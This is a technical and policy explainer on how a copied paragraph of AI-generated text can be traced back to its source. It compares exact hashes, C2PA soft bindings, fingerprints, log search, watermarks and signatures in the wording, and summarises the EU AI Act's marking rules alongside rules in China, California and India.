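Suppose an editor receives the first paragraph of the ferry answer, about 300 characters or 50 words, in an e-mail with nothing to show where it came from. She can search a database for an exact copy, then for a near copy, then ask the provider to search its log, and finally test the wording for a watermark. The exact match comes first because it is the easiest to find and the hardest to dispute.

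### Looking up an exact hash

For an exact lookup, the provider stores a hash of each answer in a database, next to the signed record. The editor's software hashes her paragraph and looks up the record with the same hash. This works even though the paragraph was copied without its signature, because the database has a copy of the signature.

A hash of the whole answer wouldn't help her, since she has only a third of it. The provider would also have to store a hash of each paragraph, much as it could sign each one separately. It should hash the text as the chat window displays it, too, because copying with a mouse drops the Markdown asterisks. Four hashes for the ferry answer take up 128 bytes. A billion such answers a day would add 128 gigabytes of hashes, which a large company can afford to store.

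A matching hash doesn't prove a shared origin, because two people can independently write the same short text. "Yes, that is correct." must appear many times in any large log, and in many e-mails written without a model. A sensible service would refuse to look up very short passages and would ignore well-known quotations, which both people and models repeat.

### Soft bindings and manifest repositories

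C2PA's general procedure for finding a lost manifest uses a soft binding, a value that can lead from content back to its manifest. The soft binding can be a fingerprint, or a watermark that contains an identifier. The manifest is stored in a manifest repository, a database run by the signer or another company. Different texts can produce the same soft binding, so C2PA forbids signers from using one in place of a hard binding, the exact hash inside the manifest.

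With a fingerprint, the editor's lookup would go like this:

1. Her software chooses a fingerprint method. It may know only one, or it may try every method in a category such as news.
2. It computes the paragraph's fingerprint on her computer.
3. It finds a lookup service. The address may be built into the software or come from C2PA's public list of methods.
4. It sends the service the name of the method and the fingerprint.
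5. The service returns the identifiers of matching manifests, with a default limit of ten.
6. The software downloads a manifest and checks its signature.
7. The editor decides whether the manifest really belongs to her paragraph.

The fourth and sixth steps are ordinary web requests. In the format that C2PA specifies, they look roughly like this:

```
GET /matches/byBinding?alg=(method)&value=(fingerprint in Base64)
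GET /manifests/(identifier)
```

A service can also accept the text itself, but sending only the fingerprint lets the editor keep an unpublished paragraph private.

The last step is much harder for text than for pictures. A manifest for a photograph can include a thumbnail, and C2PA suggests that a person compare it with the picture. The editor can't use the hard binding to confirm a match, because it covers the whole answer. The closest equivalent of a thumbnail would be the text of the answer, but a repository that displayed it would reveal private answers to anyone with a near copy.

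The same lookup can expose a false claim of origin. If a website copies a signed article and attaches its own manifest, a search may find the original manifest, which has an earlier timestamp.

By late October 2026, C2PA's list had 57 methods, ten of which accepted text. Six of those came from one company, writerslogic. Only one of the ten, from a company called Monolith, listed the address of a lookup service, and that method used SHA-256, so it could find only exact copies. OpenAI's and Anthropic's text watermarks weren't on the list. Unless the editor's software already had the address of another service, it would have nowhere to send a near-match query.

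### Near matches

SimHash, one of the fingerprints writerslogic lists, can find near matches. It cuts the text into overlapping pieces of four characters and hashes each piece. It then sets each of the fingerprint's 256 bits to the value that most of the hashes have in that position, so a small edit changes few hashes and leaves most bits unchanged. Two texts match if their fingerprints differ in at most 32 bits.

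MinHash estimates what proportion of the distinct five-word sequences in two texts appear in both. An estimate of 0.70 or above counts as a match. Both methods ignore capitalization, punctuation and extra spaces, so curly apostrophes and new line breaks don't affect the comparison.

Applying the standard formulas to the ferry answer gives these estimates, assuming that no sequence repeats and that each changed word has about four letters:

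| What the checker compares | SimHash: bits that differ (limit 32) | MinHash: shared sequences (minimum 0.70) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole answer with one word changed, against the whole answer | 10 | 0.93 |
| First paragraph, against the whole answer | 78 | 0.32 |
| First paragraph with one word changed, against the original paragraph | 18 | 0.80 |
| First paragraph with two words changed, against the original paragraph | 25 | 0.64 |

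The editor's paragraph doesn't match the fingerprint of the whole answer under either method. In its list entry for MinHash, writerslogic says that a copied paragraph matches its source. With a minimum similarity of 0.70, that is true only if the paragraph makes up most of the source or has its own stored fingerprint. The SimHash method also stores fingerprints for overlapping windows of 512 characters, but a 300-character paragraph fills too little of a window, so its fingerprint would still differ from the window's in about 57 bits.

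Edits also affect short passages most. Changing two words that are far enough apart alters ten of the paragraph's 46 five-word sequences, enough to make MinHash miss the match. The same two changes in the 150-word answer would leave the overlap at about 0.87.

Invisible characters could also distort the SimHash value. As described, the method removes only 16 of the 256 variation selectors. If one copy of an answer contained a C2PA block of several thousand selectors, most would remain and could easily affect the hash more than the visible words do.

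The vendors wrote the descriptions on the list themselves, but writerslogic concedes that these two fingerprints don't survive paraphrase. Young and colleagues, who mainly analyze images, audio and video, conclude that fingerprinting can't give high-confidence results and becomes expensive at scale. They still recommend it for manual investigations when the stakes are high. There is little reason to expect better results for text, because independent writers often use the same phrases.

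### Searching the provider's log

A provider that keeps its full output can search it by meaning as well as by wording. Krishna, Song and colleagues proposed this in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* (2023). They first built DIPPER, a model with 11 billion parameters that paraphrases whole paragraphs. Paraphrasing with DIPPER cut the detection rate of DetectGPT, a statistical detector, from 70.3% to 4.6% at a false-positive rate of 1%.

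Their defence stores every answer the model gives. When someone submits a text, the software finds the most similar stored answer and reports a match if the similarity exceeds a threshold. With 15 million stored answers, it detected 80% to 97% of the paraphrased texts, depending on the setting, while wrongly matching 1% of human texts. Sadasivan and colleagues, in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023), then weakened this defence by paraphrasing texts several times in a row.

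Fifteen million answers is a small log for a large provider. Let *p* be the chance that a human text wrongly matches one particular stored answer, and *N* the number of stored answers. If the comparisons are independent, then:

chance of at least one false match = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

A 1% error rate with 15 million answers implies a *p* of about 0.67 in a billion. If the threshold stays the same as the log grows, the errors multiply:

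| Stored answers | Average false matches for one human text | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 15 million | 0.01 | 1% |
| 150 million | 0.1 | 10% |
| 1.5 billion | 1 | 63% |
| 15 billion | 10 | over 99.99% |

A provider that generates a billion answers a day would reach the last row in 15 days. The calculation is too pessimistic, because answers on the same subject resemble one another. A human text that matches one of them will probably match many, and an unusual text may match none. The provider would still have to either raise the threshold, and so miss more paraphrases, or narrow the search by date, language or subject.

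A correct match, like a valid signature, doesn't prove that the model wrote the text, since the log also contains articles that people wrote themselves and only had the model proofread.

The European Commission's *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (2026) still treats logging as one of five approaches, alongside watermarking, structural marking, metadata and AI-text detection.

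### The privacy cost of a log

A searchable log has to keep data that many customers want deleted. Answers can contain diagnoses, legal advice and business plans, and a thief who broke into the log would get them all. Some developers already stop OpenAI from storing their conversations, so a search of its log would miss those answers. A provider that deletes everything after a month protects its users better, but it can't trace a text that appears a year later.

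Storing hashes instead of answers reduces the damage from a leak, although a thief could still guess short answers and check them against the hashes, as with the hashed requests in an output envelope. The provider could prevent this by mixing a secret key into each hash, but then only the provider could run searches. Fingerprints reveal more than hashes because a thief could use them to confirm that a rough guess at a text was close.

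Searching the log can also expose people. If anyone could search it, an employer could paste in a worker's letter of complaint and learn that she had used a model to write it. Limiting searches to the provider creates different problems. *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* (Fairoze, Garg and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who wants to know whether a model wrote a summary of her medical record but doesn't want to show the summary to the company that runs the detector. It also points out a conflict of interest when a court asks a provider whether its own model produced a harmful text. Both examples concern watermarks with secret keys but apply equally to logs.

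C2PA advises repositories to let creators remove or redact their manifests and choose which ones the public can search. It also recommends telling creators that a soft binding may lead to an older manifest containing details they later redacted.

### Testing for a watermark

A watermark in the wording survives copying and needs no log. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes a version of SynthID-Text, a method from Google DeepMind. When several words would fit equally well, a secret key and the few preceding words determine which one is used. A detector with the key checks how often the words in a text match those this process would produce.

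The editor could learn from such a test that Claude was probably involved, but not which answer her paragraph came from. Anthropic's watermark carries no information about the user or the chat, which protects privacy but means the watermark can't identify a particular manifest. Some experimental watermarks do carry an identifier. *StealthInk* (2025) tested one with 24 bits in 300 tokens. That allows about 16.8 million identifiers, but a service producing a billion answers a day would need 30 bits to number one day's answers. At the same density, that would take 375 tokens, and the whole ferry answer has only 225.

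Detection improves with length. OpenAI detected about 80% of 200-token psychology passages and about 95% of 400-token ones, with a target of 1% false positives. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In* reports much lower rates for mathematics, where the model has less choice of words. The editor's paragraph has about 75 tokens, far below the 200-token threshold in the EU's code of practice.

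Edits quickly weaken the pattern. In a separate OpenAI test on 400-token English passages, replacing 10% of the words with synonyms lowered detection from about 92% to 66%, and replacing 25% lowered it to 17%. Xiang Li, a co-author of OpenAI's technical report, told Desmarais (*AI Text Watermarking May Not Be Able to Meet the E.U.’s New Rules*) that the watermark depends on preceding tokens, so changing one word can disrupt the signal in several places.

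Paraphrase does more damage. *SAMark* (2026), which proposes a rival watermark, tested SynthID-Text at a 1% false positive rate. Before any attack, the detector found 99.2% of watermarked texts in one setting and 100% in another. After various attacks, it found between 22.6% and 53.0%. These results come from a competitor, but *VOW* (2026) also tested several watermarks and found that none remained reliably detectable after paraphrase.

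*AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026) reports that paraphrasing removed SynthID-Text from 58 of the 59 texts where the detector had found it, an even starker result. The detector also wrongly flagged 5.4% of unmarked texts. But this version of the detector, from the research toolkit MarkLLM, had found the watermark in only 20% of texts before paraphrasing, so the experiment is weak evidence about a well-tuned commercial system.

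*Watermarking* (2026) reports that Google's trial on about 20 million live Gemini responses found no significant drop in users' ratings. This is good evidence that the watermark doesn't spoil the text, but no evidence that it will survive a rewrite.

*Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (Milis, Sander et al., 2026) measured how much a public detector would help people remove or forge a watermark. Even without a detector, having a small model rephrase the text removed the watermark in 70% to 95% of cases, depending on the method. A public detector made removal easier mainly when the attacker wanted to change only a few words, but it also made forgery possible.

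One proposal splits the watermark between two keys. Each token follows one of the keys, chosen at random, and the provider publishes only one key. In genuine text, both halves of the pattern should be about equally strong. Someone who uses the public detector to forge a watermark strengthens only the public half, so the provider can detect the imbalance. The strongest forgeries passed the test for the watermark almost every time, but the check for imbalance caught most of them. The public detector can use only about half the signal, so the public would probably need longer passages than the provider does.

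### Signatures in the choice of words

Fairoze and colleagues went further and put a real digital signature into the wording. Their method works in blocks of text:

1. The model writes one block normally.
2. The software hashes this block and signs the hash.
3. It adds error-correcting data to the signature and scrambles the result so that it looks random.
4. For the first bit, the model writes another block, and the software hashes it to a single bit. If the bit is wrong, the model tries again.
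5. The software repeats this for every remaining bit.

Each attempt has about a 50% chance of giving the right bit, so the model writes two blocks on average for each one it keeps. The checker needs neither the model nor any secret. The checker's software tries each possible starting point, reads the bits from the blocks that follow, and checks the signature against the first block.

Sometimes the next word is almost certain, such as "Rex" after "Tyrannosaurus". If the software can't find a suitable block, it accepts a wrong bit, and the error-correcting data repairs it later.

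The method needs a lot of text. If each block holds one bit, the length is:

length = block length × (1 + number of bits)

Fairoze and colleagues use BLS signatures, which in a common form are 384 bits long. With blocks of 16 characters, one signature would need 16 × 385 = 6,160 characters, nearly seven times the length of the ferry answer, and the error-correcting data would add more. Putting two bits in each block would almost halve the length, but the model would then need four attempts per block on average.

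A copied passage also has to contain the whole signature. If the provider repeats signatures throughout a long text, only an unbroken passage of twice this length, or 12,320 characters, is guaranteed to include a complete one.

An edit to the first block changes the signed hash, so that signature fails. An edit to a later block is nearly as harmful, because the hash for each bit also covers the blocks before it. Changing one letter early in the signature would make about half of the later bits wrong, far more than the error correction is likely to repair. Another complete signature elsewhere in the text would still work.

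*Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (2026) presents a construction meant to make such schemes tolerate edits. Each block carries a signature of the block before it, and the signature remains valid if only a limited share of that block has changed. The construction is proven to work for substitutions. An inserted or deleted word would be harder to handle because it would shift all later text relative to the block boundaries.

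*DHMark* (2026) assigns each possible next token a label that anyone can check, and the generator favours tokens whose labels agree with an authorised message. The checker then looks for statistical evidence of that bias instead of recovering an exact signature. But the check also uses a public record tied to the prompt, the model and its settings. The editor would have to get this record separately, because the copied text doesn't include it.

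Milis and colleagues conclude that no cryptographic scheme is yet robust, fast and publicly checkable at once. For now, a signature embedded in the wording works for a long report that people copy whole, but not for a chat answer.

### Choosing a method

| Method | What survives copying | Who can check | Length needed | False-positive risk | Data stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact hash | A match, if the wording and punctuation stay the same | Anyone with access to the database | Enough words to be distinctive | Tiny, except for common phrases and quotations | 32 bytes per passage |
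| Fingerprint | A match, even after light edits | Anyone with access to the database | About a paragraph, with its own fingerprint | Grows with the database | 32 bytes per passage for SimHash, roughly 500 for MinHash |
| Log search | A match, often even after paraphrase | The provider | A paragraph or more | 1% with 15 million answers; grows with the log | Every answer in full |
| Watermark | The pattern; edits weaken it and paraphrase often removes it | Whoever has the key or access to a detector | Roughly 200 to 400 tokens | Depends on the threshold, often 1% | Only a key |
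| Signature in the wording | The signature, if a long passage stays intact | Anyone with the public key | About 1,500 tokens in the example above | Practically none | Only the keys |

The editor's best chance of tracing her 50-word paragraph is the provider's log, if the company kept the answer and agrees to search for it. If nobody has changed the text, a public database of paragraph hashes would work nearly as well and reveal much less about other users. A watermark becomes more useful if she can get the rest of the text, especially if it runs to several hundred words.

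## What the law requires for marking AI-generated text

Since August 2026, EU law has required providers to mark the text their systems generate. The official code of practice asks them to put a watermark in the wording and, if the text's format can hold it, to include signed metadata. The code leaves keeping a log optional. If copying removes the metadata, tracing the text requires either the watermark or the provider's log.

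### The provider's duty and the publisher's duty

Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, gives different duties to two groups. Under Article 50(2), providers must mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable format and make the output detectable as AI-generated or manipulated. Their methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, but only "as far as this is technically feasible". This qualification matters for text because paraphrasing often removes today's text watermarks, and a provider whose watermark is lost this way hasn't necessarily broken the law.

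The duty took effect on August 2, 2026. Tuffarelli and La Porta (2026) explain that a new paragraph, Article 111(4), gave providers of systems that were on the market before that date until December 2, 2026 to comply, so the grace period has only just ended. According to Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update*, a law firm's summary, nobody has to mark content generated before August 2.

Article 50(4) applies to deployers, the organisations that use an AI system in their work. A deployer that publishes AI-generated text to inform the public about a matter of public interest must visibly disclose that the text is AI-generated. For example, a newspaper that had a model summarise a council's decision to cut the ferry service would normally need to label the summary. The duty doesn't apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. PPC Land (2026), a marketing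 news site, reports that the European Commission expects the reviewer to have relevant expertise and at least check the facts. A spell-check or a quick approval isn't enough, and the exemption lapses if a model changes the text after the editor has approved it.

The provider's duty to mark text and the publisher's duty to label it can each apply without the other. The law firm Paul, Weiss says the provider's hidden mark doesn't satisfy the publisher's duty. Search Engine Journal says a publisher may not have to label text that carries Claude's mark. A chatbot's reply that only the user sees needs no label, but the provider still has to mark it.

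Breaking either duty can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage is higher for companies with a turnover above €500 million. For small companies and start-ups, the limit is the lower of the two, so one with a turnover of €10 million could be fined at most €300,000.

### How the Code of Practice treats text

Article 50(2) doesn't name a technique. The practical detail is in a voluntary code, written by six independent experts and published on June 10, 2026. The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) normally requires both digitally signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark. It doesn't name a metadata standard, but the news-standards body IPTC believes only C2PA meets the description.

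The Code defines free-form text as a raw sequence of characters with no container, such as text in a chat. It needs only the watermark, "given that free-form text cannot transport metadata". Text inside a PDF, a Word document or an HTML file counts as "containerised" and needs both the watermark and metadata. The ferry answer would therefore need only the watermark in a chat window, but would also need metadata if the user exported it as a PDF.

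The line between the two categories is unclear. The Code lists text shown on a website as an example of free-form text, but that text normally arrives in an HTML file, which the Code lists as a container. A signed API response is also hard to classify, since JSON is a structured format that can easily hold metadata.

C2PA's invisible characters let plain text carry metadata in a limited way, so the Code's reason for the exception is slightly overstated. They would still be a poor substitute for the watermark. A provider that prefers another technique must show that it performs at least as well, and the invisible characters don't survive word substitution, paraphrasing or character recognition, which the Code lists among the ordinary changes that marks should withstand where feasible.

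The watermark is compulsory for free-form text longer than 200 tokens, or about 150 words. The ferry answer, at about 225 tokens, is just over the threshold. Bontcheva and colleagues judge that current methods have a basic level of reliability at that length, and OpenAI's own test results for passages of that length support this. They expect the threshold to fall. The Code sets no minimum detection rate. Signatories must demonstrate low error rates, but they can use internal tests until recognised benchmarks exist.

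A provider may also log its output, which the Code describes as more suitable for text than for pictures, but a log alone doesn't satisfy the Code. A provider that keeps a log must let users control what it stores and for how long, and delete the stored output once it has served its purpose.

### The signed certificate in the first draft

The first draft, from December 2025, gave signatures a much larger role. *First Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, by Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, required a "provenance certificate" for text, a digitally signed manifest with a certified version of the output. A user could show the certificate to other people as proof of the text's origin. It would have worked much like an output envelope, and the text itself wouldn't have had to carry anything.

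By March 2026, Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026), in *Second Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, only encouraged providers to offer the certificate. The final version leaves it out. The rules for text changed in other ways too:

| Measure | First draft, December 2025 | Second draft, March 2026 | Final Code, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed certificate for text | Compulsory | Encouraged | Absent |
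| Watermark in text | Compulsory | Compulsory, except for very short text | Compulsory above 200 tokens |
| Logging or fingerprinting | Compulsory where the other marks fall short | Optional | Optional, and not enough alone |
| Marks already on the user's input | Keep all detectable marks | Keep metadata | Keep metadata where feasible |

The chairs said in the second draft that they had made some measures voluntary because these went beyond the Act, which probably explains the certificate's first demotion. Since a user can download a separate file for any text, the argument that free-form text can't carry metadata doesn't justify dropping it altogether. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the three versions, calls the outcome a "mixed balance" because the final Code relaxes some duties while adding technical detail to others.

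In practice, the loss is probably small, because someone who wanted to hide the use of a model would simply not show the certificate.

The final Code requires one signed record that could help the editor. If she submits a text to a provider's detector, she can ask for the result as a signed file containing a hash of the text, the identity of the detector and the time. She could keep this file as evidence of what the detector reported about those exact words, but the result would be no more reliable than the watermark test behind it.

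### What the guidelines exclude

The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), published on July 20, interpret the scope of Article 50. They aren't binding, but the Commission intends them to shape how national authorities enforce the law. Stephenson Harwood and Paul, Weiss both summarise the exclusions but differ on two of them.

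The marking duty doesn't cover source code. The Code's first draft still included a request for advice on how to mark source code, so the exclusion removes a hard technical problem. It also means EU law doesn't require C2PA's method of putting a manifest in a code comment. Anthropic's watermark can still appear in code where the model can choose its words freely, such as in comments.

The guidelines also exclude short outputs such as single words, image captions and interface labels from the legal duty. Most would fall below the Code's 200-token threshold anyway, but the exclusion applies even to companies that haven't signed the Code.

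Stephenson Harwood lists AI-generated translations as another exclusion, while Paul, Weiss doesn't mention them. Anthropic watermarks translations because Claude chooses every word in them. If Stephenson Harwood's summary is right, Anthropic marks more than the law requires. That would support part of Stan's complaint that Claude's watermark goes too far.

Standard editing is exempt as long as it doesn't substantially change the input or its meaning. Paul, Weiss gives grammar checks, spelling checks and format conversion as examples. The exemption is harder to apply when someone asks a model to "improve" a letter and it rewrites half the sentences. Anthropic doesn't need to decide which edits are exempt, because its watermark affects only the words that Claude chooses, and a few corrected commas leave too little to detect.

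Stephenson Harwood describes the exclusion for closed environments as covering output that stays inside an organisation and has safeguards such as access controls, while Paul, Weiss describes a narrower exclusion for interim output in industrial and product-development work. On either reading, a company with an unmarked internal assistant would have a problem if an employee pasted an answer into an e-mail to a customer. A ban on sharing would be hard to enforce because text is easy to copy, so the company would be safer using a model that watermarks all its output.

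### Detectors and submitted text

The Code requires every signatory to provide a way to detect its marks, normally free of charge. A provider with fewer than a million monthly users may charge a reasonable fee for very heavy use if its detector is expensive to run. Regulators, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers, schools and civil society organisations always get free access with no limit on requests.

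The rule has a large exception for free-form text. A provider may restrict its text watermark detector to verified experts until more reliable methods exist, because the detector's results can mislead. The editor would probably qualify as a member of the media, but a parent reading a suspicious letter from a school would not. Anthropic's private preview follows this rule.

The European Commission maintains in its question-and-answer page, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, that the Code creates no obligations beyond the Act, but the law firm Paul, Weiss considers that the requirement to provide a detector goes beyond the Act's express marking duty. The Commission can point to the word "detectable" in Article 50(2), since a watermark that nobody outside the company could check would hardly be detectable in any useful sense. But the Act doesn't specify who must have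 access to a detector or that access must be free.

A provider must delete submitted text immediately after checking it and may not keep a verbatim copy. It may briefly keep minimal data, such as traffic logs, for security. Bontcheva and colleagues also encourage providers to accept a value derived from the text that doesn't reveal its meaning. This works for an exact hash, but a watermark detector normally needs the words themselves. The editor would therefore have to trust the provider with her unpublished paragraph, which the provider would have promised to delete.

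By February 2, 2027, signatories also have to make their watermark detectors interoperable, so that people don't need to try each company's tool in turn. They can choose between several approaches:

- a standard access method that passes a query to the right detectors
- a publicly readable "signpost" in the content that indicates which detector to use
- a shared detector run by a group of signatories
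- another solution that works comparably well

The signpost looks like the least suitable option for a chat answer. It would need some of the same few word choices that the main watermark uses, and a 225-token answer has few to spare. It could use invisible characters instead, but many programs remove them. A standard access method or a shared detector would not require any change to the text.

### Keeping existing marks

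When a user gives a marked file to a signatory's system, the system should keep the metadata in the new version where this is technically feasible. Signatories' terms of use must also prohibit intentionally removing metadata, though for open-source systems a note in the documentation is enough. They may not sell or promote tools meant to defeat the marks. Signatories that run online platforms or search engines are only encouraged to preserve metadata.

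These rules do almost nothing for copied text. If someone pastes the ferry answer into another company's chatbot, it arrives with no metadata to keep, and the second model may rewrite it and weaken its watermark. Under the first draft, signatories had to keep all detectable marks on their input, which would nominally have covered this case. But the second company would have needed the first company's detector to know that a watermark was there, so narrowing the rule to metadata was realistic.

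### Who signed, and what they have done

The European Commission (2026) listed 103 signatories to the Code's provider section on November 18, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The section on visible labels had 219 signatories, and 56 organisations signed both. Amazon, Apple, xAI and the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot aren't on the provider list, but the Act still applies to any of them that offers a generative system in the EU. PPC Land reports that companies that haven't signed the Code have to demonstrate compliance another way and may face more requests for information.

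Axios reported in August (*Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection*, 2026) that Anthropic would watermark text wherever Claude is offered, starting with models launched in the EU after August 2. Anthropic explained that it had no durable way to limit the watermark to one region.

By early December, Anthropic had listed text watermarks for 19 models, including several that predate the law. On six of the older ones, the watermark may be unreliable if a developer changes the settings that control how much the model's word choices vary. This could matter legally because a company that builds a product on Claude may itself be the provider under the Act. The guidelines let such a company rely on the model's watermark, but it has to show that the watermark works in its product.

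OpenAI acted later and more narrowly. It announced in an October 5 update to *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) that it was extending its marks to text in the EU to comply with the Act. Search Engine Journal reported that developers using the API can opt in. OpenAI tells business customers they can carry its provenance signals forward without further investment, but for text, a developer would first have to turn on the watermark.

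A watermark applied only in certain regions also works poorly for text. An American user could paste an unmarked answer into a report for a French client, and PPC Land notes that the Act can apply to companies outside the EU when people use their systems' output inside it. Anthropic avoids this gap by marking text worldwide, but that includes text for people whose own laws don't require it.

Google had a head start because its researchers developed SynthID-Text, and the company already watermarks most of its AI text, according to Information Age. Meta, Microsoft and Mistral signed the same commitments, but signing is weak evidence that their text already carries a working watermark.

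### China, California and India

China's rules took effect on September 1, 2025, almost a year before the EU's, and rely much more on visible labels. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Watermarking* (2025) describes a national standard that covers text as well as images, audio, video and virtual environments. For each type, the standard specifies where the label goes and what information it must contain.

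Under the accompanying Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, a text service can put a notice at the beginning, end or a suitable point in the middle of the text. It can also show the notice in the surrounding interface, but a notice there isn't copied with the text. To address this, the Measures require a visible label in the file when the service offers a download, copy or export function. This works well for a downloaded document. It is less clear how the requirement applies to a copy button, which puts text on the clipboard without creating a file. The requirement also doesn't cover text that users select and copy themselves.

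Chinese providers must also put hidden information in the file's metadata, including the provider's name or code and a number for the content. The Measures don't require a digital signature, so this information is easier to forge than a C2PA manifest. They encourage watermarks but don't require them. A user can ask for output without the visible label if she accepts responsibility for labelling it herself. The provider must then keep a record for at least six months, which could help investigators later.

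California's AI Transparency Act became operative on August 2, 2026, the same day as Article 50. It requires providers of generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users to offer a free detection tool, include hidden disclosures in the output and give users the option of a visible one. These duties cover only images, video, audio and combinations of them, so the Act does not require providers to mark the output of a text-only chatbot.

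India's amended rules for online intermediaries took effect on February 20, 2026. They require visible labels and, where technically feasible, permanent metadata on "synthetically generated information". The final definition covers audio, visual and audio-visual content that looks real and depicts a person or an event, so it leaves out ordinary written answers. A draft from October 2025 had referred to artificially created information in general, which could have included text.

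### What a pasted copy still satisfies

The EU provider's duty concerns the output of its system, so the provider doesn't break the law each time someone copies a paragraph without its metadata. The more useful test is whether the recipient still gets the mark that the law required at the start. For the ferry answer, pasted as plain text, the results are these:

| Required mark | Whole answer, about 225 tokens | First paragraph, about 75 tokens |
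|---|---|---|
| EU watermark | Present, though a detector may miss it | Too short for reliable detection |
| EU signed metadata in an exported PDF | Lost | Lost |
| EU publisher's visible label | Lost, unless the label is text and the reader copies it too | Lost, unless the label is text and the reader copies it too |
| Chinese visible label | Present if it is within the text and the user leaves it there | Present only if it is in that paragraph |
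| Chinese file metadata | Lost | Lost |
| California and India | No mark required | No mark required |

Anyone can read the Chinese label without a detector, but the person who pastes the text can easily delete it. The EU watermark is much harder to remove by accident, but most people who receive the text can't detect it.

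## What marking can achieve when only some providers and tools take part

A mark helps a reader only if the provider added it, it survived until the text arrived, and somebody looked for it. Multiplying the three shares gives a simple measure of coverage:

coverage = share signed × share whose mark survives × share checked

The second share is a proportion of signed text only, and the third is a proportion of text that still has its mark. The result is the proportion of all AI-written text that checks identify. The same formula works for watermarks, with "watermarked" in place of "signed".

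### Two illustrative examples

The figures in this table are assumptions. In both cases, half the text is AI-written, and no human-written text has a mark.

| | Open web | Closed system |
|---|---|---|
| Share signed | 70% | 100% |
| Share whose mark survives | 10% | 90% |
| Share checked | 50% | 100% |
| Coverage | 3.5% | 90% |
| Chance that a text with no mark found is AI-written | 49.1% | 9.1% |

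The last row follows from Bayes' theorem. If *p* is the share of text that is AI-written and *c* is the coverage, then:

chance of AI, given no mark found = p(1 − c) / (1 − pc)

If a checker examined 1,000 AI-written passages from the open web and 1,000 human-written ones, it would identify 35 of the AI passages. The other 965 would make up 49.1% of the 1,965 passages with no mark found. In the closed system, where one company runs the assistant, the word processor and the checker, only 100 of the 1,100 passages with no mark found would be AI-written, or 9.1%.

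On the open web, "no mark found" includes passages that nobody checked. A reader who checks a passage herself can leave out the third share, the fraction of passages that get checked, which raises coverage to 7%. If she finds no mark, the chance that the passage is AI-generated still falls only from 50% to 48.2%. Lowering it to 25% would require coverage of two-thirds.

When a detector makes mistakes, the reliability of its flags also depends heavily on the share of text that is AI-written. Schnell imagines a detector that flags 95% of AI essays and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. If half of all essays are AI-written, 95% of flags are correct. If only 1% are, about 16% of flags are correct. A signature mostly avoids this problem because human text almost never has one by accident.

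The 70% in the open-web example is a possible future figure. For ordinary text, the current figure is close to zero because the big providers' APIs don't yet sign their answers in a way that outsiders can check. Providers have made more progress with watermarks. By mid-August 2026, Google said it was marking text from the Gemini app and website, while Search Engine Journal's *What A Claude Watermark Can & Can't Tell You About Authorship* found no specific policy on marking text at Meta or Microsoft. In October, *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reported that ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU would carry a watermark within weeks.

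A watermark survives copying much better than a signature, but very few people can check it. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, access to its detector starts with researchers. If providers watermark 70% of AI text, 80% of those watermarks remain detectable, and somebody checks 5% of the texts with detectable watermarks, coverage is 2.8%, slightly lower than in the signature example.

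People may not use a mark even when it is available to everyone. For *Signals of Provenance* (2025), Ide, Park and colleagues interviewed 28 people, 13 of them blind or with low vision, as they looked at AI-generated images, videos and audio on social media. Participants often overlooked the platforms' own AI labels and relied more on titles and comments. The share of text checked for marks will probably stay low unless software checks it automatically.

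### When an assistant gets its own answer back

Pasting an assistant's answer into a new conversation with the same assistant comes close to a closed system, since one company produced the text and now receives it. Suppose a user pastes the first paragraph of the ferry answer and adds "Is this still right?" on a new line. The software around the model could handle the message like this:

1. It looks for a signed envelope that came with the paste, or a manifest in invisible characters. If it finds one, it checks the signature and removes the invisible characters.
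2. If that fails, it canonicalises the paste, hashes each paragraph and sentence, and looks for the same hashes among the account's recent answers.
3. It labels any matching passage as model-written before the text enters the model's context, which is everything the model reads before it replies.
4. It labels the rest "unknown".

For this message, the labels might look like this:

```
[
  { "characters": "1-300",
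    "origin": "model-written",
    "evidence": "paragraph hash" },
  { "characters": "301-321",
    "origin": "unknown" }
]
```

The labels have to go in a part of the input that the user can't write to. Otherwise anyone could type "model-written" above an invented answer. The labels should also record only where the text came from, not whether it is correct, because the model may have repeated something the user supplied, or the information, such as a timetable, may have changed since it answered.

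The lookup needs little storage. One hash for the whole ferry answer, three for its paragraphs and nine for its sentences take 416 bytes, so 10,000 such answers would need about 4.2 megabytes. If the lookup searches only the user's own account, she can't use it to find out what the assistant told somebody else. The provider should ignore very short sentences and delete the hashes when she deletes the conversation.

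Quotation and rewriting affect each step differently:

| Step | First paragraph only | Whole answer, one word changed in the first paragraph | Whole answer in other words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the envelope | Fails, unless the paste includes the extra hashes from a hash tree | Fails for the first paragraph; a hash tree can still verify the other two | Fails |
| Check the embedded manifest | Finds nothing, because the manifest follows the last word | Finds a manifest that doesn't match | Finds nothing, or a manifest that doesn't match |
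| Look up hashes | Finds the paragraph | Finds eight of the nine sentences | Finds nothing |
| Label the text | Model-written | Model-written, except for one sentence | Unknown |

Half a sentence would not match any hash, but if the provider still has the old conversation, its software can find those words by searching the text directly.

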